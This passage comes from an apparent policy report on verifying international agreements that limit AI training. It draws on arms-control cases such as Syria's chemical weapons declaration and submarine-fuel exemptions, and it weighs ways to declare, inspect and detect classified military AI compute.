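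North Korea is the best example of a state exposed by its own declaration. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Samples from its reprocessing plant indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and had probably made more than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea kept the waste. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had found the lie in less than a year because North Korea had given them a number to test and a building to sample. But catching the lie did not stop the program, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

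### Syria's chemical declaration

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. To avoid American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations.

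Syria's declaration, filed on October 23, 2013, listed 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. Ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014, and the OPCW later verified that all of the chemicals and 27 production facilities had been destroyed. Even if Syria kept everything that inspectors could not account for, it probably gave up most of its stock.

Members began to doubt Syria's declaration within six months, and in April 2014 the OPCW sent a Declaration Assessment Team to check it. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the team asked for the program's original records, but Syria often replied that they did not exist or that it could not get them. The team therefore interviewed people who had worked in the program, visited sites and took samples. Syrian officials sat in on the interviews and received copies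 of the recordings, which probably discouraged witnesses from talking freely.

Even so, the team's questions led Syria to amend its declaration 17 times. It added:

- a production facility and four research and development sites
- research on five chemical agents it had not mentioned
- several thousand munitions
- equipment at several sites, and details of weapons tests

Syria's amendments to its declaration always matched what the team had already found, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Following Discussions Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2021). Syria therefore volunteered almost nothing. The team could still make progress because each answer gave it something new to test.

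Syria had not declared that it made nerve agents or put them into weapons at one production facility. Over seven years, samples from the site repeatedly contained traces of nerve agents, and Syria's explanations did not account for them. The team interviewed 13 people connected with the site, and their accounts were inconsistent and contradicted the official version. In 2020 the OPCW told Syria to declare everything it had produced there. Syria replied that discussions were continuing.

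Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics, allowed that oversight or poor record-keeping might explain some of the omissions. That is plausible for a secretive program in a country at war, but it is a poor explanation for several thousand munitions, or for nerve agents that the official account could not explain.

Syria stopped cooperating in 2021, when it refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert. By September 2023 the team had raised 24 issues and settled four. The rest included the fate of several hundred tons of chemical agents and ingredients and several thousand large munitions, which the OPCW could not verify.

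Attacks during the civil war were a second line of evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. By 2023 an OPCW fact-finding mission had confirmed 20 uses of chemical weapons in Syria, most involving chlorine and three involving sarin. Investigators attributed several attacks, including some with sarin, to government forces, and two mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State. In 2018 the convention's members reasoned that if Syria was using chemical weapons, it could not have declared and destroyed them all. They took away its vote in 2021, but Syria still did not complete its declaration.

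### What investigators have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors back. The OPCW holds that Syria's legal obligations survived the change of government, so its 2013 declaration could still be corrected. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been part of the program, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

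By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these places. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained chemical warfare agents. In May a team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Syria declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them in August. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reported that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. The OPCW's head said that in early November inspectors also found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's report for Syria's state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons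 from ousted regime* (2026).

The new government has also handed over about 100,000 documents on the program, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). These may not all be the records the assessment team wanted, but they make the old government's claim that it had so few records hard to believe.

Much about Syria's program remains unknown. In May 2026 the OPCW still listed as open 19 of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declaration, up from 24 raised by 2023. While these questions stayed open, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. At the Security Council in June, France said that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal the scale of the hidden program. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was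 assigning blame and said the organization had compromised itself long ago. But by September, Russia was commending Syria's progress in destroying the materials.

### How much the declarations helped

| Program | Concealment under the treaty began | First official challenge | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1980, after the deaths in Sverdlovsk | 1992, when Russia admitted it |
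| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991, after the Gulf War | 1991, when inspectors photographed equipment |
| Syrian chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014, when the OPCW questioned the declaration | 2026 for hidden munitions, though Syria admitted other omissions earlier |

Syria's declaration was the most detailed of the three, and it drew an official challenge soonest. It named sites where inspectors could take samples, and it listed substances they could compare with the results. The Soviet Union's 1975 statement gave other states nothing to test. Iraq's reports on its reactor fuel were detailed, but the fuel was where Iraq said it was.

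Detailed declarations also helped inspectors gain access. Syria's declaration under the convention gave the OPCW grounds to ask about gaps in it for a decade, and to return when a new government allowed it. By then the OPCW had a list of unanswered questions and knew which sites it wanted to see. Inspectors starting from scratch in 2025 would have had much less information.

The OPCW's questions reduced what Syria could hide and put its government on the record as dishonest, but they did not stop Assad from using sarin while he was in power. The files and the munitions turned up because he fell.

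The delays are the bigger problem for AI. In the reference case, states want warning of a rival's training run, and the run may take only a month or two. If they confirmed a hidden run nine years later, the model would be long obsolete. Syria's record suggests that a detailed declaration might raise doubts within months, but that quick proof is unlikely. Inspectors in Syria could also find traces of nerve agent in a building years later, whereas an AI developer can erase a computer's records.

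### The programs nobody found

We can't tell from these cases how often cheating succeeds, because we don't know how many programs were never found. If outsiders found three hidden programs, the detection rate would be 100 percent if states had hidden only those three and 25 percent if they had hidden twelve, but historians would have the same evidence either way. Governments can also wrongly believe that a state is hiding weapons, as when the United States went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

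The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Moscow admitted its program just after the Soviet Union broke up, Baghdad after losing a war, and the Syrian munitions turned up after rebels took Damascus. Upheavals like these free witnesses to talk and open archives and storerooms. A government that stays in power controls the witnesses, archives and storerooms, so historians are less likely to know about its secret programs. Washington and Beijing would sign an AI agreement as stable governments, and a rival that suspected either of hiding a training run could not count on a collapse to reveal whether it had.

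## Could classified AI work be exempted or declared only in part?

A rival will mostly learn about a government's classified AI work from what that government agrees to disclose, unless the government collapses and its archives open. Governments could disclose only part of this work, as states have often done with secret programs in arms control, and most of those arrangements have a possible AI version.

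| Design | Precedent | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded exemption | Submarine fuel under nuclear safeguards | A state takes a stated number of chips out of its detailed declaration |
| Totals only | American and British warhead figures, yearly civil plutonium statements | One figure for all military and intelligence chips |
| Managed access | Chemical weapons inspections | Inspectors check one fact at a military data center while the host covers the rest |
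| Confidential exchange | START's site diagrams | Only the rival government or a small cleared group sees the list |
| Delayed disclosure | None in force | A state seals its records now and opens them later |

### A bounded exemption for submarine fuel

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty forbids them to make bombs, but it does not forbid every military use of nuclear energy. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military purpose, which in practice means fuel for submarines. It sets several conditions:

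- The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that the material will not go into a weapon.
- The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
- Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

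The agency has to consent to the arrangement, but its consent covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It can't judge whether the state needs the submarine or ask for classified information about it.

Australia and Brazil are the main test cases. Under AUKUS, its 2021 defense pact with Britain and the United States, Australia plans to acquire American submarines in the 2030s and later build its own. In 2023 it asked the IAEA to negotiate a paragraph 14 arrangement. Each reactor runs on weapons-grade uranium. Outside estimates put the amount at several hundred kilograms, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. But Australia will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units that need no refueling, and it has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program. To remove the uranium, it would have to cut a submarine open, and it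 would then need a plant to turn the fuel into bomb material.

Brazil is designing its own nuclear submarine and had opened talks with the agency by 2022. Its fuel would be less dangerous because the uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. But Brazil enriches uranium and would make the fuel at home, so the material would pass through several workshops before reaching a reactor, and a state could divert some at any of them. The wording of Brazil's safeguards agreement is also different, because it refers to special procedures for submarine fuel rather than to suspending safeguards.

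China has objected that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover weapons-grade uranium supplied by a nuclear-armed state. Other critics trust Australia but worry about who will use the clause next. Iranian officials, for example, have talked about nuclear-powered ships since 2012.

An AI agreement could copy most of paragraph 14. A state might remove 30,000 H100s from its detailed declaration for intelligence work, report their number and type, and return them to the declaration when the work ended. It would keep its sites, projects and models secret. At 40 percent efficiency, the chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, so a rival would know the most computation the exempt program could use for training in that time. No exemption in AI law gives outsiders such a limit.

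The comparison fails because chips are easier to divert than submarine fuel. Converting the fuel for use in a bomb takes time and special equipment, but chips that translate intercepted messages in the morning could be part of a large training run by the afternoon. The clause also relies on inspectors watching everything around the exemption, including where the fuel enters and leaves it. If reviewers couldn't check how many chips had gone into the exempt program, a state could put in twice as many as it reported.

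### Totals for warheads and plutonium

In May 2010, at the start of a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads the previous September, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. Earlier administrations had kept the current size of the stockpile secret. The Obama administration published it partly to get credit for the cuts and partly to press other states to be more open. About three weeks later, Britain announced a ceiling of 225 warheads for its whole stockpile.

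Both governments later became more guarded. The first Trump administration declined to release the 2018 figure. The Biden administration published the total in 2021, then turned down requests for it until 2024, when it reported 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. In 2021, Britain raised its warhead ceiling to 260 and stopped giving figures for its operational stockpile and deployed warheads, arguing that ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations.

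The warhead totals showed how large the arsenals were and whether they were growing or shrinking, without exposing any base or design. They were fairly safe to publish because independent analysts had already come close to the American number. No outside group has comparable experience counting military AI chips, so a rival would learn more from a first official total and have less to compare it with.

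A total also depends on what the state counts, as the Moscow Treaty showed. The 2010 American figure left out several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. A state could similarly leave out chips that a contractor owns, or chips that it has ordered but not installed.

Nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, agreed in 1997 to publish annual statements of their civil plutonium. Under the guidelines, they report separate figures for plutonium in storage, in fuel manufacture and in fresh fuel at reactors, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the rounding could hide several bombs' worth. The statements are still useful for tracking stocks as large as Britain's, which is well over 100 tonnes.

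In its last statement, China reported about 41 kilograms as of the end of 2016. It then stopped filing while it built a reprocessing plant and reactors that could greatly increase its stock. The guidelines carry no penalty for stopping. A government that expects its military chip total to rise steeply would have the same reason to stop publishing, although rivals would notice.

Even an honest declaration may not match the physical stock. In 1996 the United States published a history of its government plutonium since 1944. The records showed 2.8 tonnes more than the government could find, enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Officials blamed much of the difference on early estimates of how much plutonium the reactors had made and on poor measurements of waste. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in waste tanks, but reviewers should still expect honest declarations to contain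 errors.

### A chip balance

A military total is more useful when reviewers can compare it with other figures. Suppose chipmakers' records show that a state has received 1,000,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100. The state declares 800,000 civilian chips, listed by site, and reviewers are satisfied that they are there.

| What the state declares | Chips left unexplained | Time in which those chips could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
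|---|---|---|
| 800,000 civilian chips, with military chips fully exempt | 200,000 | About two weeks |
| The same, plus a military total of 150,000 | 50,000 | About two months |

By declaring one number and no site names, the state has cut the unexplained stock by three-quarters, to 50,000 chips. Some of those may be broken, in transit or in a warehouse, and the reviewers can check that without asking about any secret program. Intelligence agencies can concentrate on the smaller gap.

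The total still doesn't show how the state uses its 150,000 military chips. The declaration would be the same whether they sorted satellite images all year or finished a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every 19 days. In the reference case, the rival wants to know about the training runs. Asking the state to report training and other work separately would help only if somebody could check the split.

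The state could also hide chips by inflating its declared military total. If it had a secret cluster of 50,000 chips, it could declare 200,000 military chips instead of 150,000, and the accounts would balance. The rival would be more reassured than before, but mistakenly. Given the gaps in American plutonium accounts, a balance with no gap might even be a reason for suspicion. The calculation also assumes accurate delivery records, but outsiders usually have to rely on estimates.

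One remedy is to make the state divide its military total among sites identified only by code. Suppose it claims 200,000 chips at 20 coded sites, 10,000 at each, but five of the sites don't exist. If inspectors choose three codes at random and ask to see the chips, they have about a 60 percent chance of picking at least one false site. With five codes, the chance rises to about 81 percent. The state would reveal the locations of only a few sites. Inspectors would need to arrive at short notice or check serial numbers, because the state could otherwise truck the same chips from one site to the next.

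### Letting inspectors into a sensitive site

To visit a military data center, inspectors would need rules on what they could see. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed set for a suspected site, which it calls a challenge inspection:

1. One member accuses another and names a place. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it.
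2. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the site, and the state has to record the vehicles leaving it.
3. The state must let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last 84 hours.
4. Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose only some of the buildings.
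5. If the host refuses to show something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

The rules protect secrets well. An inspector could confirm that a building contains no nerve agent without learning that it contains a new radar. The risk of abuse comes mostly from the time the rules allow. A host with four and a half days could remove a good deal, although traces of chemicals are hard to clean up completely. Governments that suspected others of cheating preferred to avoid a confrontation, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat.

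Computer records are easy to erase, so inspectors at a data center would do better to check things that are slow to change, such as the number of chips and the cables between them. The cables matter because large training runs need thousands of chips to constantly exchange corrections to the model at very high speed, while chips that only run a finished model can work in small groups that take in and send out text.

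*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that the operator divide its chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the equipment and leave cameras to show whether anyone later changed it. They would not need to see any code, data or models.

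Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connections between groups to around 1 megabit a second, compared with 400 gigabits or more inside a modern data center. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. Even if engineers compressed the correction to each parameter to a single bit, one exchange of corrections for a model that size would take more than four and a half days at the slower speed, against about a second at the faster one. A full training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The slower connection could still carry tens of thousands of words of text a second.

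An intelligence agency could use this method to show that its cluster was not taking part in a large training run, without revealing what the cluster was doing. This would give the rival more of what it wants to know than a bare total would. But methods for training across weak connections are improving, and a state that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its chips. Staff could also smuggle in a radio link, so Scher and Thiergart suggest shielding each group against radio signals.

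The limit would not stop an agency from training on a small scale, either. At 40 percent efficiency, 128 H100s would need about six years for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run but only about three weeks for a 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP run. The smaller run is enough to tune an existing model on secret data, which public evidence suggests is the most likely kind of classified work.

### Keeping AI away from military sites

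Some of the difficulty comes from where a government puts its chips. If an AI cluster shares a base with stealth aircraft, inspectors who come to count chips may also see the aircraft, which gives the host a good reason to refuse them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, and they judge that governments could follow this advice within one to two years. They also prefer tracking chips to tracking data centers, partly because a rule covering every large data center would include buildings that run a government's classified networks and may hold no AI chips.

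*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives similar advice and recommends that states start following it now, before any agreement exists, to keep later inspections possible. START set a precedent by banning long-range missiles from space-launch sites so that nobody could confuse missiles with space launchers.

Separating AI data centers from other secret military work costs little at a new site but a lot at an existing one. It can also expose secrets. A data center on a base is one building among many, whereas a stand-alone one that serves an intelligence agency shows rivals where the agency does its computing. Armed forces also have practical reasons to keep some computers on their own bases, since a link to a distant site can fail in a war. A state acting in bad faith could deliberately put its most important cluster beside its most secret weapons,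 where inspectors would have the hardest time getting in.

### A data center that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work anyway. They look for ways to check a computation without seeing it. Their main proposal relies on a neutral data center, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together:

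1. The state runs a job at its own data center. Security features on the chips, or devices attached to the network, produce digital fingerprints of the code and data.
2. The state sends the rival these fingerprints, which commit it to one version of events but reveal nothing about the content.
3. Later, it sends the code and data in encrypted form to the neutral data center, and the rival sends its tests, which can also stay secret.
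4. The neutral data center confirms that the material matches the fingerprints and runs the tests.
5. Both sides receive the result, such as whether a run stayed under a limit, and nothing else.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar for nuclear inspections. They developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. It measured the contents behind a barrier and displayed only a red or green light. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the governments never used it in an agreement.

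In the reference case, a neutral data center could confirm the size of a classified training run while keeping the code, data and model secret. The cluster itself could not be kept secret, because the scheme also requires both sides to inspect the hardware at the state's own site and keep monitoring it.

As a partial answer for armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest building data centers in shipping containers. Both sides could inspect a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the owner could then move it to an undisclosed location. The rival would know how many containers there were but not where to target them. So far, they have only recommended the idea as a topic for research. The monitoring equipment would have to report without revealing its location, and the owner would have to trust that the location stayed hidden.

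The neutral data center would be an obvious target for spies, and each side would suspect the other of having tampered with the chips inside it. Scher and Thiergart expect building one might take years of joint work. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable, and that some of the necessary network equipment might be ready in months.

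They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, rating the prospects for verifying rules on it as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. An inspector who examined a drone closely enough to learn what its software could do would also learn how to defeat the drone, and its owner could load different software the next day. Declaring training runs avoids that problem because the declaration covers only activity in the data center, but the rival learns nothing from it about which weapons later use the model.

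### Telling only the rival, or telling it later

Under START, nuclear rivals exchanged site diagrams and coordinates through a separate classified agreement, and this worked well. The same approach would suit a list of company data centers.

Confidential declaration does much less to protect an intelligence program, because the agency is usually hiding the program from the rival government itself. Negotiators could limit the list to a few cleared officials on each side, or give it to the kind of neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest. Either way, secrecy would depend on those people keeping quiet. An official who learned that a rival had a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be under heavy pressure to tell war planners.

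Confidentiality also makes false declarations easier to sustain, because two governments might both prefer to keep quiet about a violation that would embarrass them.

A state could instead disclose its secrets late. Scher and Thiergart describe a cryptographic escrow, in which a state encrypts its full declaration, hands it over at the start, and then opens one part at a time, for example as negotiations make progress. Once it has handed over the declaration, the state cannot change its account to fit what the rival has discovered. A state could also encrypt its entries together, so that the rival could not count them.

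An intelligence agency might, for instance, seal the date, site and size of each classified run in the month it took place, and open the entry three years later. By then the model would probably be out of date, so the agency would lose little. The rival could check the old entries against chip records and satellite images to judge how honest the state had been. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for military systems whose owners are willing to prove compliance eventually but not during a war.

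Delaying disclosure gives up the main purpose of the reference case, which is warning. A state that planned to break away could seal honest entries for years, then leave out the one run that mattered, and nobody would discover the omission until the entries were disclosed. Delayed disclosure would work better alongside a current total, which would give the rival some idea of scale in the meantime.

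### A draft treaty with no military exemption

The fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty goes far beyond the reference case because it would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities.

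The draft has no general exemption for defense or intelligence. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would give the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters, with locations and available serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine, but the text does not list military work among them.

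Article VII would instead allow different inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they enter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which have nothing to do with AI. They also concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair and make the treaty harder to accept.

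Lighter inspection would protect a state only by collecting less information, since the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. Training would not qualify for lighter inspection. Before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week, the state would have to show the technical body its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An American intelligence agency would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to tune a model on intercepted Chinese messages in a run that large.

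These rules would catch the small tuning runs that a high reporting threshold misses. They would also expose far more about intelligence work than the United States or China has ever agreed to show the other. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist today, and they expect it only if leaders become convinced that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival.

Initially, the draft treaty would also let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own classified site. A state that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order. But the order requires the agreement of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist only of those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state needs three-quarters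 of the council to stop an inspection.

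## Could outsiders find a classified AI program that was never declared?

The draft treaty would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own classified sites, so a suspicious rival would have to rely on its own intelligence. It would need to find secret data centers and learn what happens inside known ones that only cleared staff can enter. Published research suggests that outsiders could probably find a very large hidden cluster but would often miss one with a thousand chips. They have hardly any way to tell from outside whether a visible military site is training models.

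### How big a hidden data center could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the cluster size at which each search method stops working. Detection depends heavily on heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which its operator has to remove as heat.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Could satellites pick it out if nobody were hiding it? | Time to finish a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run |
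|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes | About 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly, because its large cooling equipment is unusual on a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Rarely, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have similar cooling units | About 9 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No, because it fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive exterior | About 8 years |

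The last column uses the same 40 percent efficiency as the earlier examples.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In testing, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. American building data help explain the result. About 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers would be unusual there.

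Four missed sites are a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers with public images can. But the table assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal and call the range very uncertain. They leave out gaming chips and ordinary processors, and don't examine how the US and China would check each other's enforcement.

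These limits make a reporting threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP hard to enforce. A cluster barely large enough for satellites to find would finish a run of that size in a month, possibly before anyone had looked closely at the building. The same cluster would need more than nine months to reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which would give analysts more time to notice it, but the higher threshold would also exempt more small runs.

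### Counting chips instead of looking for buildings

Analysts can also look for an undeclared program's chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to check, partly because AI developers can't do without it.

Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites that house about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the low share doesn't mean owners are hiding the rest.

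Epoch did much better at tracing owners, matching 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster and doesn't imply that one exists. A million H100s in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw about a gigawatt, but a cluster of 10,000 would be near the limit of what satellites can find. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is or who is using it.

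The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips if both cooperated, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the project's proposed deal between the two governments. Most chips are in very large data centers, and the governments could trace others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia. Based on Epoch's total, the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under ten days.

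*Additional research for Plan A* describes the project's modeling of covert programs as a best guess. A reader's comment under it put the project's median estimate for a secret program at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That estimate may assume a larger future stock of chips, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 98.5 percent figure.

Sales records are most valuable for finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but rate satellites and power readings as very useful only at 10,000 and above. They argue that even a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Tracing is easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and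 Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today.

This method depends on who holds the records. An American agency could ask Nvidia for its customer list but would have no such access to Huawei's, and China would have the reverse problem. Smuggling leaves another gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The upper figure would equal Koopmanschap and Barten's whole unexplained remainder.

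### What other evidence adds

Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Construction changes a large area over many months, but once the roof is on, analysts can no longer see the equipment inside, and the cars in the parking lot show little except that people work there.

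Images can still expose a false claim. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. These are good precedents for catching exaggerated declarations, but in both cases analysts already knew where to look.

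Electricity use can point to a site, because most businesses use less power at night and data centers run almost constantly. But outsiders need the utility's records, which a rival government is unlikely to hand over, and some other customers use power in a similar pattern. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Aluminum smelters and paper mills also run day and night.

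Suppliers know about projects before they are finished. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that make specialized data center equipment, since a cluster needs much more than chips. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a report that would treat unexplained delays in deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers as a sign that China was diverting them to its own projects. This signal is weak because, according to the same report, China would also delay parts to slow American repairs, and ordinary shortages cause delays too. Customs records and bank reports, which Wasil and colleagues recommend, could show whether a country was importing more hardware than its known data centers needed.

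Investigators can also track AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If many of those few hundred changed jobs and dropped out of sight, rivals might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a similar silence would be less informative now.

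Insiders may be the best source of evidence, as they were for the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs. An American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those informants report to their own government and the law protects them, whereas an intelligence officer who told a rival state about a classified cluster would be committing a serious crime. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore ban retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevented such reports, and oblige states to offer asylum to informants and their families. An agreement consisting only of reports and questions would include none of these protections.

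Intercepted communications are of limited help because nearly all the distinctive traffic during training passes between chips inside the cluster, where outsiders can't observe it. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic signals can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

### Seeing the building but not the work

The National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, is in plain view, and press reports before it opened put its power supply at about 65 megawatts. That would be enough to run roughly 65,000 H100s, which could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in four and a half days. The same power could instead be used to store and search intercepted messages. There is no public evidence that the site trains AI models, and a foreign analyst could not tell from even perfect photographs whether it does.

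An analyst's estimate of a site's power may also be rough. Epoch's method, which counts cooling units, put Colossus at between 200 and 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Even an exact figure would set only an upper limit on the site's computing. According to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to non-AI work, so a large data center might contain no AI chips.

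Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but they concede in their notes on the draft treaty that gathering intelligence on a rival may not be feasible in many areas, "such as efforts conducted inside military facilities". This is partly why they want strong protection for whistleblowers.

Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. But they assume that inspectors have continuous physical access to every known site and can, as a last resort, have it shut down, and they do not assess whether governments would agree to this. The assumption may be reasonable for commercial data centers, but no government has accepted anything close to these terms for a classified military one, so inspecting known military sites becomes a harder problem than finding hidden ones.

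Knowing how much a closed site computes might not be enough either. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) argues that negotiators will probably need checks that hold up against deliberate cheating, particularly if an agreement covers military AI, and that confirming only totals, such as the compute used in a training run, would probably be insufficient.

### Twenty-eight ways to check, eight of them for secret projects

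*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the most detailed list of options, with 28 mechanisms that governments could use if they had agreed to ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, such as AI companies, and include stationing auditors in their offices and using AI to review their code. Five check what known chips are doing. Three aim to stop dangerous models, methods and data from being developed or spreading.

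The other eight are for covert projects. The reference case gives reviewers no right of entry, so it matters which of the eight a rival could use on its own.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Usable without the suspected state's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secure channels, rewards and asylum | Partly, since the state can punish informants |
| Intelligence on known targets | Watching likely violators, including their hiring and chip rentals | Yes |
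| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Searching for people and groups nobody suspects yet | Yes |
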